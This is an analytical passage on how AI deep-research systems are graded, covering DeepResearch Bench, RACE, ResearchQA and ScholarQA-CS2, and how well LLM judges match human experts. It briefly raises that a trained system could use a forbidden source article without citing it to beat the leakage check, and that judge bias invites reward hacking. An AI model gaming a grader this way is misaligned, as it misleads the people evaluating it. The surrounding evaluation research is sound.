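FACT also has difficulty with sentences that need two sources, like the earlier one about cycling. It judges each pair of statement and source separately, so both citations fail unless the model splits the sentence into two statements. Both would be correct by Liu, Zhang and Liang's definition.

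RACE and FACT together don't check whether a report is true, because RACE's judge can rely only on memory to catch false claims. Ben Avraham and colleagues later ran experiments on such errors.

### How well RACE agrees with people

To test RACE, Du and colleagues recruited more than 70 people with master's degrees and relevant expertise. For each of the 50 Chinese tasks, three of them scored reports by four systems. Four reports make six pairs, so there were 300 pairs in total. The researchers averaged the three people's scores to find the higher-scoring report in each pair, then checked whether RACE also scored that report higher.

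DeepResearch Bench also tests versions of RACE with parts removed or changed. With the plain prompt in the table, the judge gives a single overall score without criteria or a reference.

| Grading method | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| Full RACE | 71.3% |
| RACE without any weights | 71.1% |
| RACE with the same criteria for every task | 68.3% |
| RACE without the reference report | 66.6% |
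| Plain prompt | 58.9% |
| People with each other | 68.4% |

*DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, ICLR 2026) concludes that its methods agree closely with expert judges. RACE is clearly better than a plain prompt, but I don't think the table shows that it judges better than a person.

 

The gap between RACE's 71.3% and the human 68.4% is about nine pairs out of 300, which could easily be chance. The two figures also seem to measure different things. RACE's figure measures agreement with the average of three people's scores, while the human figure apparently measures agreement between individuals. An average varies less than one person's scores, so it is easier to agree with.

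The human scores are also a weak standard. The annotators agreed with each other only 68% of the time, and random guessing would agree with them about half the time if ties are rare. They spent an average of 1.5 hours on four reports, or about 22 minutes each. Du and colleagues estimate that a thorough review of one report takes 30 to 60 minutes, even for someone with a doctorate.

The researchers left 13 of the 50 tasks out of two further measures because the annotators disagreed too much. They judged this by each task's intraclass correlation, which compares how much scores differ between reports with how much they differ between people scoring the same report. The correlation was negative on those 13 tasks, meaning that people disagreed about the same report more than the differences between the reports' average scores would lead one to expect. On the other 37 tasks, RACE's scores had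 an average correlation of 0.60 with the human scores. That figure covers only tasks on which people agreed at least somewhat, while the 71.3% covers all 50.

Du and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.995 between RACE's scores and human scores when they average each system's scores over all tasks. The figure comes from only four systems, and the plain prompt reaches 0.989, which suggests that almost any method can rank four systems of clearly different quality.

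The evidence for criteria tailored to each task is thin. Using one generic list for every task lowered agreement by 3 points, again about nine pairs. The weights that RACE generates made almost no difference. Having a reference and some kind of criteria seems to matter more than who writes the criteria or how they are weighted. But the study covers only Chinese tasks, and nobody compared the model's criteria with criteria written by specialists for the same tasks.

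### Scores in 2025 and 2026

Google's system came first in 2025, followed by OpenAI's. The project has since rescored these systems with GPT-5.5 as the judge. The Meituan LongCat Team reproduces the leaderboard as of 14 September 2026.

| System from 2025 | RACE, original judge | RACE, GPT-5.5 | Citation accuracy | Effective citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Research | 48.9 | 50.0 | 81.4% | 111.2 |
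| OpenAI Deep Research | 47.0 | 47.8 | 78.0% | 40.8 |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 42.3 | 43.1 | 90.2% | 31.3 |
| Grok Deeper Search | 40.2 | 41.2 | 83.6% | 8.2 |

The 2025 citation figures show how little RACE reflects citation quality. Two ordinary models with search tools, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Perplexity's Sonar Reasoning Pro, had nearly the same RACE scores, 40.7 and 40.2, but their citation accuracy was 94% and 39%.

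Google's lead is somewhat suspect because Gemini 2.5 Pro was the judge and Google's deep research system, running on the same model, wrote the reference reports. A judge may favour writing that resembles its own. But Google's system also leads when GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, is the judge, so a biased judge can't be the whole explanation. The references and criteria stayed the same, though, and could still favour Google's system. Apart from any bias, its score near 50 is expected, since the benchmark compared its reports with others from the same product, written at about the same time.

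Newer systems score higher. In September 2026, the Meituan LongCat Team tested four with GPT-5.5 as the grader. LongCat-DeepResearch scored 55.25, ChatGPT's deep research system 54.95, Claude's 53.43 and Gemini's 50.21. The top entry on the official leaderboard, ATH-Voicepica-DeepResearch, had 55.99. With the compression undone, OpenAI's system earned about 8% fewer marks than the reference report in 2025 and about 22% more in 2026.

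The differences at the top are much less informative. LongCat leads ChatGPT by 0.30 points, and the Meituan team doesn't claim that the lead is statistically significant. The human study doesn't show whether such a small gap is meaningful, because it tested RACE's ability to distinguish systems from early 2025, whose scores were much further apart.

### Reference reports from April 2025

The reference reports have not changed since April 2025, when they came from one of the best systems available. Most of the leading systems now beat them. A score of 56 means that a report earned 27% more marks than the reference. No report can average more than 10, so a reference beaten by that margin can have averaged at most about 7.9. The judge can allow higher scores by marking the reference down, but it must then distinguish between excellent reports by comparing each with the same weaker one.

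Some of the rise in scores may also come from newer material on the web rather than better systems. A system tested in September 2026 can search 17 months of material that didn't exist when Google's system wrote the references. On a question about remote work, for example, it can include vacancy rates from 2026 and look more comprehensive for that reason alone. Rerunning a 2025 system on today's web would show how large this effect is.

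An outdated reference can also lower a good report's score. In the pay transparency example, suppose the reference gives the former threshold of 250 staff and a new report correctly gives 100. The judge has no search tool to check which figure is current. If its training data covers only the old law, it may treat the reference as confirmation that 250 is right and mark the new report down.

### A new judge in May 2026

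The judge changed because Google had announced that it would deprecate Gemini 2.5 Pro on 17 June 2026. According to the project's GitHub repository, *DeepResearch Bench*, the team chose a replacement by having three newer models score the 200 reports from the human study and comparing their scores with the human ones.

| Candidate judge | Agreement with people on pairs | Correlation across systems | Composite score |
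|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 73.0% | 0.897 | 71.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.3% | 0.901 | 70.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.0% | 0.868 | 70.1 |

The composite averages four measures, including the two correlations computed on filtered tasks. GPT-5.5 had the highest composite and became the official judge, while the smaller GPT-5.4 mini took over FACT. The margin was slim, since 73.0% and 71.3% differ by five pairs out of 300.

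According to the announcement, all three candidates beat the human baseline of 68.8% by 1.3 to 3 points. Those margins subtract the human pairwise figure from the candidates' composite scores, which are a different measure. On pairwise agreement alone, the margins are 2.2 to 4.2 points. Surprisingly, all three newer models had a lower correlation across systems than the old judge's 0.995, and GPT-5.5's composite is slightly below the old judge's 72.6. The human baseline also rose from 68.4% to 68.8%, so the old and new figures may not be exactly comparable, but they don't show that a year of progress in language models made the grading much better. The human scores may be too noisy to reveal an improvement.

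For a few weeks the project kept two leaderboards and accepted results from either judge. From 1 June it accepted only results judged by GPT-5.5. The team promised to rescore the systems from its original paper, but other developers had to resubmit their work to stay on the new leaderboard. The update also changed how the program removes citations from very long reports, so the change of judge may not be the only reason old and new scores differ.

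The four systems from 2025 gained between 0.8 and 1.1 points under the new judge and kept their order. These gains are small compared with the changes in *DRACO*, as one would expect from a ratio that cancels out the judge's strictness. But even the smallest gain is more than twice LongCat's lead over ChatGPT. LongCat's 55.25 is therefore better compared with Gemini's rescored 49.98 than with the 48.88 in the original paper when measuring progress since 2025.

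## DeepResearch Bench II and ResearchQA: criteria extracted from expert publications

People can write the facts a judge needs into the criteria, but this takes a lot of work. It takes less work to have a language model turn experts' published findings into criteria. These criteria also give the judge facts that may be missing from its memory.

### From article to criteria

*DeepResearch Bench II*, released in January 2026 by the team behind the first DeepResearch Bench, took this approach. It uses 132 openly licensed articles, one for each task, on questions like those in the first benchmark. Many are literature reviews, on subjects as different as solid-state batteries and laser treatment for melasma, a skin condition. The team chose articles whose conclusions came from gathering and analysing public information rather than laboratory experiments.

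A language model reads each article and writes a task and a set of criteria. A judge then applies the criteria to the article. If the article meets fewer than 90% of the criteria on facts or on analysis, the model has probably invented some of them, so it writes a new set. Next, annotators remove redundant or illogical criteria and clarify the wording. Finally, subject experts check that the criteria match the article, matter for the task and rely on public data. This stage took more than 400 hours, or about three hours per task. The whole process produced 9,430 yes-or-no criteria, about 71 per task.

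Each criterion contains the expected answer. For example, a criterion requires a report to name a mismatch in the structure of jobs as a reason small cities lose workers, rather than just to give reasons. The score is the share of criteria met, with no deductions for errors.

An average task has 53 criteria for information recall (facts and figures), 13 for analysis (conclusions drawn from them) and 6 for presentation (structure and format). All count equally, so information recall makes up about three-quarters of the score, and minor facts can affect it a lot. The team's prompt for the model includes a sample rubric about the Dutch museum scholar Peter van Mensch. Of its 67 information recall criteria, 38 each require one title from his list of publications. Omitting a two-page article about museum studies in Amsterdam lowers the score as much as omitting where he earned his doctorate. The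 experts may have trimmed such lists in the final tasks, but the criteria are still weighted equally.

Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with human graders on 91.8% of verdicts across ten reports. This agreement shows that the judge can tell whether a report contains a given point, but not that higher-scoring reports are better. Hwang and colleagues compare benchmarks and report that DeepResearch Bench and ResearchQA have been tested against people's preferences between whole answers, but that DeepResearch Bench II has not.

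### Results

In late 2025, no system met half of the criteria. The table shows the two best and the worst of the eight systems the team tested, followed by the four that the Meituan LongCat Team tested in 2026.

| System | Judge | Information recall | Analysis | Presentation | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (o3), 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40.0 | 49.9 | 89.2 | 45.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.1 | 48.9 | 91.9 | 44.6 |
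| Tongyi, 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.0 | 35.9 | 86.1 | 29.9 |
| LongCat, 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 46.4 | 60.7 | 83.1 | 51.4 |
| Claude, 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 44.4 | 51.2 | 81.0 | 48.2 |
| ChatGPT, 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 42.0 | 52.3 | 87.0 | 47.2 |
| Gemini, 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 41.8 | 51.3 | 84.8 | 46.7 |

All of these systems, even the weakest, present their reports well, but the reports lack more than half of the required facts. The top score rose by only 6 points, compared with 18 on ResearchRubrics, but the judge also changed, so the real improvement could be larger or smaller. The top score on Mercor's *DeepResearch Bench II* leaderboard is higher, at 56.1%, on a slightly smaller set of 130 tasks and 9,287 criteria.

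Better research methods do raise scores on the benchmark. When Meituan kept its older model but replaced a simple loop of searching and writing with its multi-agent workflow, the score rose from 33.1 to 48.7.

### Keeping the source article out of reach

A system that finds the source article can copy the answers from it. The prompt therefore names the article and instructs the system not to use it. The team can't enforce this in commercial products, whose search tools it doesn't control, so the grading program also checks for citations to the article. If the sentence that satisfies a criterion cites the article, the program records −1 instead of a pass, and the report gets no credit for it. The leakage rate was 13.2% for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max system and below 5% for the other seven systems.

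The true rates may be higher, because the check catches only systems that cite the article. A system that reads the article but cites one of its references instead gets full credit, as does a model that memorized the article in training. A system trained on this score could learn to use the article without citing it. *DeepResearch Bench II* recommends that developers block the articles in the search tool, which would stop a system from reading them during the test but not from using what it had memorized.

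Blocking the source article also makes the task less realistic. A careful researcher with a question about solid-state batteries would probably start with a recent review, but the system isn't allowed to use the one that best fits the question. The facts must also be available elsewhere. When Meituan makes training tasks from review articles, it checks this with a program that searches for other sources, excludes the original article and drops any factual criterion that the remaining pages don't support.

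### ResearchQA: surveys and a model's memory

In *ResearchQA*, Li, Chang and colleagues (2025) at the University of Pennsylvania applied the idea to 21,400 questions in 75 fields. They identified about 54,000 survey articles from leading journals and conferences, and used GPT-4.1 mini to turn sections of these articles into questions with reference answers. One question is how the frequency of terms in training data affects a language model's numerical reasoning. The questions are much narrower than those in DeepResearch Bench II, and the systems were told to answer in 250 words.

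The model also discarded questions for which it predicted that experts' answers would vary widely. This makes grading more reliable but removes many of the open questions that make research reports hard to grade.

The model writes survey criteria from the question and the reference answer taken from the survey, and memory criteria from the question alone. It then merges the two sets, removes duplicates and any criteria that cite papers missing from Google Scholar, ranks the rest by importance and keeps up to eight. About 61% of the criteria in these hybrid rubrics come from the survey.

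Thirty-one annotators with doctoral-level expertise gave similar ratings to samples of all three kinds of criteria. They thought 84% to 86% of the criteria deserved at least a sentence in the answer, and 69% to 74% would make the answer worse if left out. Criteria drawn from a model's memory had the highest rate of empty, unclear or mistaken items, at 11%, and some named papers that don't exist. A model's memory seems to be a decent guide to what an answer should discuss, but not to which papers it should cite.

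Li and colleagues also asked experts which of two answers they preferred. The experts agreed with each other 84% of the time. GPT-4.1 mini agreed with them 71% of the time when it simply chose the better answer. The team then combined these direct choices with the rubric:

$$\text{score}(A)=4(d_1+d_2)+\sum_{i=1}^{K}c_i$$

The judge compares the answers twice, once in each order, and $d_1$ and $d_2$ are each 1 if it prefers answer $A$ and 0 otherwise. The score $c_i$, from 0 to 4, measures how fully $A$ covers criterion $i$. If $A$ wins both comparisons but gets 18 points for coverage while $B$ gets 27, $B$ wins by 27 to 26, so the rubric scores can outweigh the judge's direct preference.

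This method raised agreement to 74%, closing about a quarter of the gap between the judge and the experts. Hybrid rubrics improved agreement in seven of eight fields and were the best of the three kinds of rubric in five. These results are modest evidence for using surveys. The hybrid rubrics also went through an extra round of ranking and filtering, which may explain part of their advantage. The test is also partly circular, because GPT-4.1 mini wrote the criteria, wrote some of the answers and was the best judge.

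Perplexity's deep research system scored highest, with 75% coverage. It fully met only 11% of the criteria that require a particular paper, and about half of those that require limitations or comparisons. On a smaller set of questions, its answers grew from about 270 words to 1,430 without the word limit, and its coverage rose from 76% to 85%.

Finding the source survey made little difference to coverage. Perplexity's system cited the survey in 21% of its answers, and coverage was about 1 point higher in those answers than in the rest. Of the 13 systems that cited source surveys, eight had higher coverage when they cited the survey and five had lower. This isn't a controlled comparison, because the answers with and without the survey were for different questions. A short answer graded on eight criteria also gives a system less opportunity to copy from the source than a report graded on 71.

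### One author's coverage

Each source article in DeepResearch Bench II meets nearly all of its own criteria, because the model that wrote the criteria had to rewrite any set that the article failed. The paper describes the points that systems miss as a gap between them and human experts, but it compares each system with one group of experts on the contents of their own article. A fairer comparison would include the score of a second expert's article on the same question. The prompt for writing criteria also makes similarity to the human article the goal, in conclusions as well as facts, so a report that reaches a different but defensible conclusion can lose points for analysis.

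*RubricAtlas* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) extracts requirements that recur across many reports of the same type, so that its criteria don't rely on one author. It uses 3,079 Chinese financial reports from 64 institutions, sorted into 99 types with a median of 30 reports each. For example, 14 of 21 reports on oil and gas producers, each about a different company, address which capabilities give the company an advantage over its competitors and whether that advantage can last. The criteria require a report to name the capability, compare the company with named competitors and discuss what could erode its lead.

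In their data, the typical report covered only 54% of the questions for its type, and 53% when the questions were selected without using that report. If one expert's report covers about half of what other experts regularly discuss, a score near 50 on DeepResearch Bench II may not be far below what a second expert would get. The comparison is rough because financial reports differ from literature reviews, and some cover less simply because they are short.

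The choice of report also affects scores. When Wang and colleagues graded each task using only the questions found in its source report, scores rose by 10.5 points, compared with 1.2 for random sets of the same size. Among the ten systems, about nine of the 45 pairs swapped places in the ranking, compared with about four for random sets. Some of these swaps mean little because several systems had nearly equal scores. Ten reports per type were enough to recover 96% of the questions and nearly the same ranking. The experiment selected from existing criteria instead of extracting new ones from each report, so it doesn't exactly reproduce the method of DeepResearch Bench II.

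Requirements drawn from pooled reports apply to every oil company, so they can't contain the facts about any one of them, and the judge loses the knowledge that made expert publications useful. *RubricAtlas* measures whether an analysis is complete, not whether it is correct. Its two judges agreed well on completeness (a kappa of 0.71, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) but much less on general rules about faulty facts and reasoning (a median kappa of 0.16).

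*FinResearchBench II* (Luan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) doesn't use expert publications. Language models derived 14,450 candidate criteria from ten systems' reports on 104 real financial questions. The team kept a criterion only if three LLM judges agreed on all ten reports, which left 3,687, then dropped those that every report met or every report failed, leaving 2,600. On a sample, the judges agreed with three experienced financial analysts about as well as the analysts agreed with each other. This supports the judges' verdicts but doesn't show that the criteria are important. An expert's article can also contain a point that every system missed, but this method is poorly suited to finding such shared weaknesses, because the candidates come from the systems' own reports and the last filter removes any criterion they all fail.

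*DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) draws on Wikipedia, another source with many authors, and derives 44,102 criteria for 144 cases from networks of related topics. The best of 16 systems scored 57.0% on a measure that combines how many research directions a report covers with how deeply it follows them.

### After the publication date

A criterion taken from an article can go out of date after the article is published, like the threshold of 250 staff in the pay transparency example. The expert review in DeepResearch Bench II may not catch this, because the experts check the facts against the article. The review may miss errors in the article for the same reason.

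The benchmark deals with most such changes by stating a period in the task. One task asks for a review of portfolio management methods up to April 2024. A later method can't make that task's criteria wrong, but the task doesn't test whether a system can find the latest evidence. *FinanceHarness* (2026) raises a related objection for financial research, that DeepResearch Bench II doesn't distinguish between finding evidence from before a cutoff date and predicting what happened afterwards. A system that searches the web today could look up the outcome instead of predicting it.

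ResearchQA gives each question a cutoff based on its survey's publication date, but about 30% of the sources that systems cited were newer. On average, this changed coverage by only about 1.3%. The answers to some questions could still have changed with little effect on that average, and a criterion taken from the old survey gives no credit for the new finding. This matters more as the surveys age, and *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* still used ResearchQA as a benchmark in June 2026.

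## ScholarQA-CS2: what experts disagree about when they compare answers

ScholarQA-CS2 takes the criteria for each task from the answers of several systems, whereas DeepResearch Bench II takes them from one published article. ScholarQA-CS2 comes from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit, and is part of a larger suite of tests for scientific work described in *AstaBench* (Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues, 2025). In 2026, Hwang and colleagues, also at Ai2, had experts compare reports that the benchmark had scored.

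In their study, experts in the field agreed on which of two reports was better for 55% of pairs. This suggests that a research question doesn't fully specify what makes an answer good, because if it did, experts should usually agree.

### Real questions and pooled criteria

The test set has 100 computer science questions that people typed into OpenSciLM, a tool that answers questions from scientific papers. A language model filtered 8,000 queries down to about 3,500 that were in English, about computer science and clearly worded. Four authors then examined a random 200 by hand and chose the final 100. Another 100 questions from an earlier benchmark serve as a development set. Because the team removed vague questions, unclear wording probably explains little of the experts' disagreement.

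The benchmark averages a report's scores on four measures. One of them, answer recall, which Bragg and colleagues call answer coverage, is the share of necessary points that the report covers. To find those points, the team collected answers to each question from eight deep research systems and two language models without search. A model listed the points that each answer treated as necessary, labeled each one "answer critical" or "valuable", and merged points with similar meanings. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, gives a report 0, 1 or 2 for each point, and critical points count double.

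One rubric is for a question about how AI hallucination relates to AI bias. It has five critical points, such as defining both terms and explaining their shared causes, and four valuable ones, such as giving real-world examples. Each critical point is worth 1/7 of the score and each valuable point 1/14, so a report that fully covers only the critical points scores 5/7, or 0.71.

Each point comes with examples taken from the systems' answers. One example in this rubric is that AI systems hallucinated symptoms for Black patients 34% more often than for white patients. Bragg and colleagues describe no step that checks such details, so a system's false claim could end up in the rubric as an example of a good answer, and the judge has no search tool to catch it. To keep the criterion from going out of date, the team instructs the model to put short-lived names, such as software versions, in the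 examples instead.

These rubrics fall between static and evolving ones. Their criteria come from actual answers, but those answers all date from before 24 June 2025, so a newer system gets no credit for a point that none of the original ten systems made.

A system might also gain from having contributed to the rubric. To measure this, the team rebuilt the rubrics for each of five systems without that system's answers. Answer recall fell by an average of 2.5 points for Elicit, SciSpace and Ai2's own Asta Scholar QA, and by less than 1 point for the OpenAI and Perplexity systems. Recall is a quarter of the total score, so a 2.5-point drop lowers the total by about 0.6 points. With rubrics drawn from only four systems, the average drop in recall was 5 points.

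Experts preferred the pooled rubrics. Hwang and colleagues showed five experts three rubrics for each of 25 development questions: the pooled one, one that people had written for the earlier benchmark, and one that a model had written from memory with DeepResearch Bench's method. In this rare direct comparison of human and model criteria for the same questions, the pooled rubric won 70% of its comparisons, the memory-based one 40% and the human one 28%. But the experts ranked rubrics partly by how comprehensive they were, which favors a list pooled from ten answers. Nobody tested whether the preferred rubrics also produce better grades.

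### Relevance and citations

Answer relevance is the share of paragraphs that bear on the question. In an example from the judge's instructions, a paragraph on animal welfare in South Africa may be relevant background for a question about horses there, but one on the welfare of pigs is not. Hwang and colleagues added this measure because they found systems strayed off topic more often than they invented things outright.

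The last two measures are citation recall and citation precision, and partial support counts towards precision. The judge reads quotations that the system supplies with its report, not the cited papers themselves. It gives half credit when only a title is available and the title suggests support. It doesn't check that the paper exists or contains the quotation, so Ai2 discarded quotations from models that had no access to the literature and would probably have made them up.

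In a follow-up study, 15 researchers checked 80 claims using the same quotations as the judge. Their verdicts on full support for a claim matched the judge's in 69% of cases, and their verdicts on single citations matched in 75%. The judge was more lenient in 85% of the disagreements. If that share holds for disagreements about full support, the judge's citation recall on these claims was about 22 points higher than the researchers'. Much of this gap is probably the judge's error, because whether a quotation supports a claim depends less on taste than most questions about a report do.

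On the 2025 ScholarQA-CS2 leaderboard, Asta Scholar QA came first with up to 87.9, followed by Elicit with 85.5 and SciSpace with 84.6. OpenAI's system scored 79.4 and Perplexity's 67.3. Bragg and colleagues attribute the three leaders' advantage to the citation measures.

### Three ways of assigning questions

Hwang and colleagues hired five annotators, four with doctorates and one with a master's degree. Four were computer scientists, and the fifth was a mathematician who had annotated computer science texts before. For each question, an annotator read reports by three systems and awarded gold, silver and bronze medals for overall quality, with ties allowed. Each question took 45 to 50 minutes. A set of medals gives three pairwise judgments, so the 200 questions in the main study gave 600 pairs. Two annotators judged each pair.

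The three reports came from a pool of six systems: Asta Scholar QA, a small Qwen model that Ai2 trained on Asta Scholar QA's output, Elicit, STORM, and OpenAI's and Perplexity's deep research systems. Two smaller studies varied how well the annotator knew the topic.

| Setting | Questions | Annotators | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 200 from the test and development sets, assigned at random | 5 | 600 |
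| Near-expert | 20 from the test set, chosen by annotators as within or near their field | 4 | 60 |
| Deep-expert | 25 new ones, written by annotators on topics they knew intimately | 5 | 75 |

In the two smaller studies, annotators also rated each report on the benchmark's four measures before awarding medals, which raised the time to 90 minutes per question.

### How often experts and the benchmark agreed

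In the main study, two experts gave the same verdict on 55.0% of pairs. The possible verdicts were a win for either report or a tie, so random guesses would match about a third of the time if all three were equally common. The 55.0% figure counts a tie against a win as a full disagreement. Hwang and colleagues report that agreement rises to 82.9% if such cases get half credit, but that figure is too high. Even if all of the remaining 45% were such cases, half credit would raise agreement to only 77.5%.

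The figure does fit if those cases got full credit. The experts would then have disagreed on roughly 28% of pairs about whether there was a winner, and chosen opposite winners on only 17%. Much of their disagreement would be about whether the difference between two reports was large enough to matter.

The benchmark's score matched the experts' preferences on 51.6% of pairs, nearly as often as the experts matched each other. Small differences in score counted as ties, with the threshold set so that ties were about as common as they were among the experts. By contrast, *LFQA-E* (Fan, 2026) tested 17 automatic methods of grading long answers and found that none performed comparably to human judgment.

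| Score compared with experts' preferences | All pairs | Pairs on which both experts agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the four measures | 51.6% | 62.4% |
| Answer recall | 47.3% | 54.3% |
| Citation precision | 42.3% | 59.0% |
| Citation recall | 41.9% | 58.4% |
| Answer relevance | 34.5% | 35.2% |

In the right-hand column, where both experts gave the same verdict, the benchmark still gave a different one on more than a third of pairs. Disagreement between the experts can't explain those mismatches. Answer relevance did about as well as guessing. In both columns, the average matched the experts more often than any of its component measures did, so the measures do seem to capture different things that experts care about.

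### Ranking the six systems

To compare whole systems, Hwang and colleagues averaged the results for each system and compared the two rankings using Kendall's rank correlation. This is the share of system pairs that the two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It ranges from −1 for reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones.

| System | Experts' ranking | Benchmark's ranking |
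|---|---|---|
| Asta Scholar QA | 1 | 1 |
| Ai2's trained Qwen model | 2 | 3 |
| OpenAI | 3 | 5 |
| STORM | 4 | 4 |
| Elicit | 5 | 2 |
| Perplexity | 6 | 6 |

Six systems make 15 pairs. The rankings agree on 11 pairs and disagree on 4, which gives a correlation of 7/15, or 0.47. Bragg and colleagues reported the same correlation earlier for the test questions. The later study's main figure is 0.40, which is impossible for six systems without ties, so it may be an average over the two question sets. The correlation was only 0.25 for the ranking of reports on single questions.

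Elicit accounts for three of the four reversed pairs. When Hwang and colleagues excluded it, the correlation across systems rose from 0.40 to 0.70, and agreement on single pairs rose from 51.6% to 58.9%. When they counted only pairs on which both experts agreed, the two rankings of the remaining five systems were identical.

The team had converted all reports to one format, which differed from the layout Elicit intended, and suspects that the experts marked Elicit down partly because of how its reports looked. But the researchers who checked citations also found Elicit's claims confusing, so the benchmark may overrate it. Leaving out the system with the worst fit is bound to improve the result, so 0.70 is better read as a sign of how much one system can affect the result than as the benchmark's real accuracy.

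Ai2 both made the benchmark and competes in it, and the experts' ranking offers some reassurance about that. They put Ai2's two systems first and second, so its lead isn't just a product of its own scoring rules. But Ai2 hired the experts and chose the format in which they read the reports, and no outside group has repeated the study yet.

### Near-experts and deep experts

The benchmark's overall score matched 65.0% of the near-experts' preferences but only 57.3% of those of the deep experts, who know the topic best. The table also shows how often the judge agreed with the annotators' ratings on each measure.

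| What the study compared | Near-experts | Deep experts |
|---|---|---|
| Overall preference and benchmark score | 65.0% | 57.3% |
| Answer recall | 58.3% | 60.0% |
| Answer relevance | 43.3% | 54.7% |
| Citation precision | 50.0% | 50.7% |
| Citation recall | 63.3% | 53.3% |

Hwang and colleagues suggest that the judge has enough knowledge to estimate how a general researcher would assess a report, but not how a specialist would. The fall in citation recall fits this explanation, because specialists know the literature and so have firmer expectations about how much support a claim needs. Near-experts have to rely more on the report and its quotations, which are all the judge has.

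The evidence for this explanation is weak. The percentages amount to 39 pairs out of 60 and 43 out of 75, and samples this small often differ by that much by chance. The two comparisons also differed in more than expertise. The deep experts wrote their own questions, a fifth annotator joined them, and FutureHouse's Falcon replaced Elicit because the team couldn't access Elicit. The judge also agreed more with the deep experts on answer relevance.

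In a further experiment on relevance, the team showed annotators 151 places in 20 reports where the judge had disagreed with them, along with the judge's reasons where it had given any. The annotators could keep their answer, switch to the judge's, or call the difference subjective. Near-experts and deep experts both kept their own answer only 15% to 17% of the time. Near-experts were more likely to switch, while deep experts were more likely to call the difference subjective. So the judge's verdicts on relevance were defensible more often than the agreement figures suggest, although a confident explanation can also lead people to abandon a correct answer.

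Hwang and colleagues recommend near-experts as the standard for a benchmark meant to reflect what general readers need. Deep experts are better for measures that depend on detailed knowledge of a topic.

### Noise or different wishes

Experts may disagree because judging is noisy. An expert who spends 45 minutes comparing three long reports might well rank them differently the next day. Experts may also disagree because they want different things from a report. The distinction matters when writing a rubric, because averaging over more experts reduces noise but hides real differences in what they want.

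The most direct test would be to have the same person judge the same reports twice, some weeks apart. Hwang and colleagues do not report doing this, so the available evidence is indirect.

Some of the evidence points to noise. The experts agreed with each other on 73.1% of pairs comparing Asta Scholar QA with Perplexity, the best and worst systems in their ranking, but on only 55.3% of pairs comparing the two best systems. When reports are nearly equal in quality, readers have little basis for choosing, and what they happen to notice can decide the verdict. The many disagreements over ties also fit this explanation, as do the near-experts who changed their minds about relevance after reading the judge's reasons. But a difference in what readers value can also decide between reports of about equal quality, so the lower agreement on close pairs doesn't rule out differing values as an explanation.

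Other results suggest that annotators want different things. One annotator's medals followed their own ratings of relevance and answer recall most closely, while another's followed citation recall and relevance. A third annotator's medals didn't follow the benchmark's citation scores as the others' did. Organization, flow and the amount of background also mattered more to some annotators than to others. These profiles rest on at most 30 pairs per person, and in the smaller studies each annotator judged different questions, so some of the variation may come from the questions.

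The ratings of answer recall are stronger evidence that much of the disagreement lies in how people weigh qualities against each other. The judge's recall scores matched near-experts' overall preferences on 25.0% of pairs, but their ratings of recall on 58.3%. The judge and the near-experts had a fairly similar idea of which report covered more, but the near-experts didn't always prefer that report.

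Both explanations are probably partly right, but the study doesn't show how much each contributes. It does support the premise that a question alone doesn't determine what a good answer is, at least for five people and one field. ScholarQA-CS2 weights its four measures equally, while these experts would each have chosen different weights. Publishing the four scores separately lets readers apply their own weights.

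Users can also settle some of this by saying what they want. Wiggers (2026) reports in *Open-sourcing AstaBrief, the fast report-generation model in Asta* that users of Ai2's research tool often supply substantial context and many constraints, such as a particular method, population or setting. A rubric that includes those constraints relies less on guesses about what the user wants.

Because experts disagree with each other, a judge that disagrees with one of them isn't necessarily wrong. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026), a paper on learning from people with differing preferences, makes this point about its own raters. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting known errors in reports, since the right verdict is then a matter of fact.

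### Why a good ranking can hide bad grades

With Elicit left out, the rank correlation across systems is 0.70, but agreement on single pairs is only 58.9%. Averaging over many questions explains most of this difference. Suppose one system writes the better report on all 100 questions, and the judge picks the better report only 60% of the time. If its mistakes are independent, the judge has about a 97% chance of favoring the better system on a majority of the questions. For a user comparing two particular reports, the judge is still right only 60% of the time.

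Averaging over many questions cancels out only random errors. If a judge consistently overrates one system's style, adding questions makes the wrong ranking look more certain. This may have happened with Elicit, which placed second on the benchmark but fifth in the experts' ranking. Random errors also partly cancel out over many answers in training, but a consistent bias encourages reward hacking.

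People's judgments average out in the same way. In *Ideation Arena* (2026), a panel of 105 researchers compared research ideas written by language models. Two panelists agreed on overall quality only 56.8% of the time, yet the leaderboard from more than 6,000 votes stayed stable when the mix of panelists changed. This stability shows that another panel would probably produce a similar ranking, but it doesn't show that the ranking is right.

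Averaging helps less when systems are close in quality. The benchmark agreed with the experts on 83.7% of pairs from Asta Scholar QA and Perplexity, but on 43.4% of pairs from the two best systems. The same scoring method can therefore look excellent or poor depending on which systems are in the test. This and the treatment of ties are reasons not to compare the 51.6% directly with RACE's 71.3%, which came from four systems of clearly different quality.

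The model card for *AstaBrief-8B*, Ai2's model for writing cited reports, gives a much higher figure for two other judges, which selected the model's training data and agreed with human preferences 95% of the time. The team then kept only pairs on which both judges chose the same winner. This is sensible for training data, but it discards many close calls, the pairs that caused the most trouble in the expert study.

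Comparisons like these are possible only when researchers publish the details. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026) examined how computational linguistics papers from 2023 to 2025 used people to evaluate long texts. The review covered 284 papers read by hand and more than 1,800 others read with a language model's help. It found that many papers did not make clear who made the judgments, what they measured and how.

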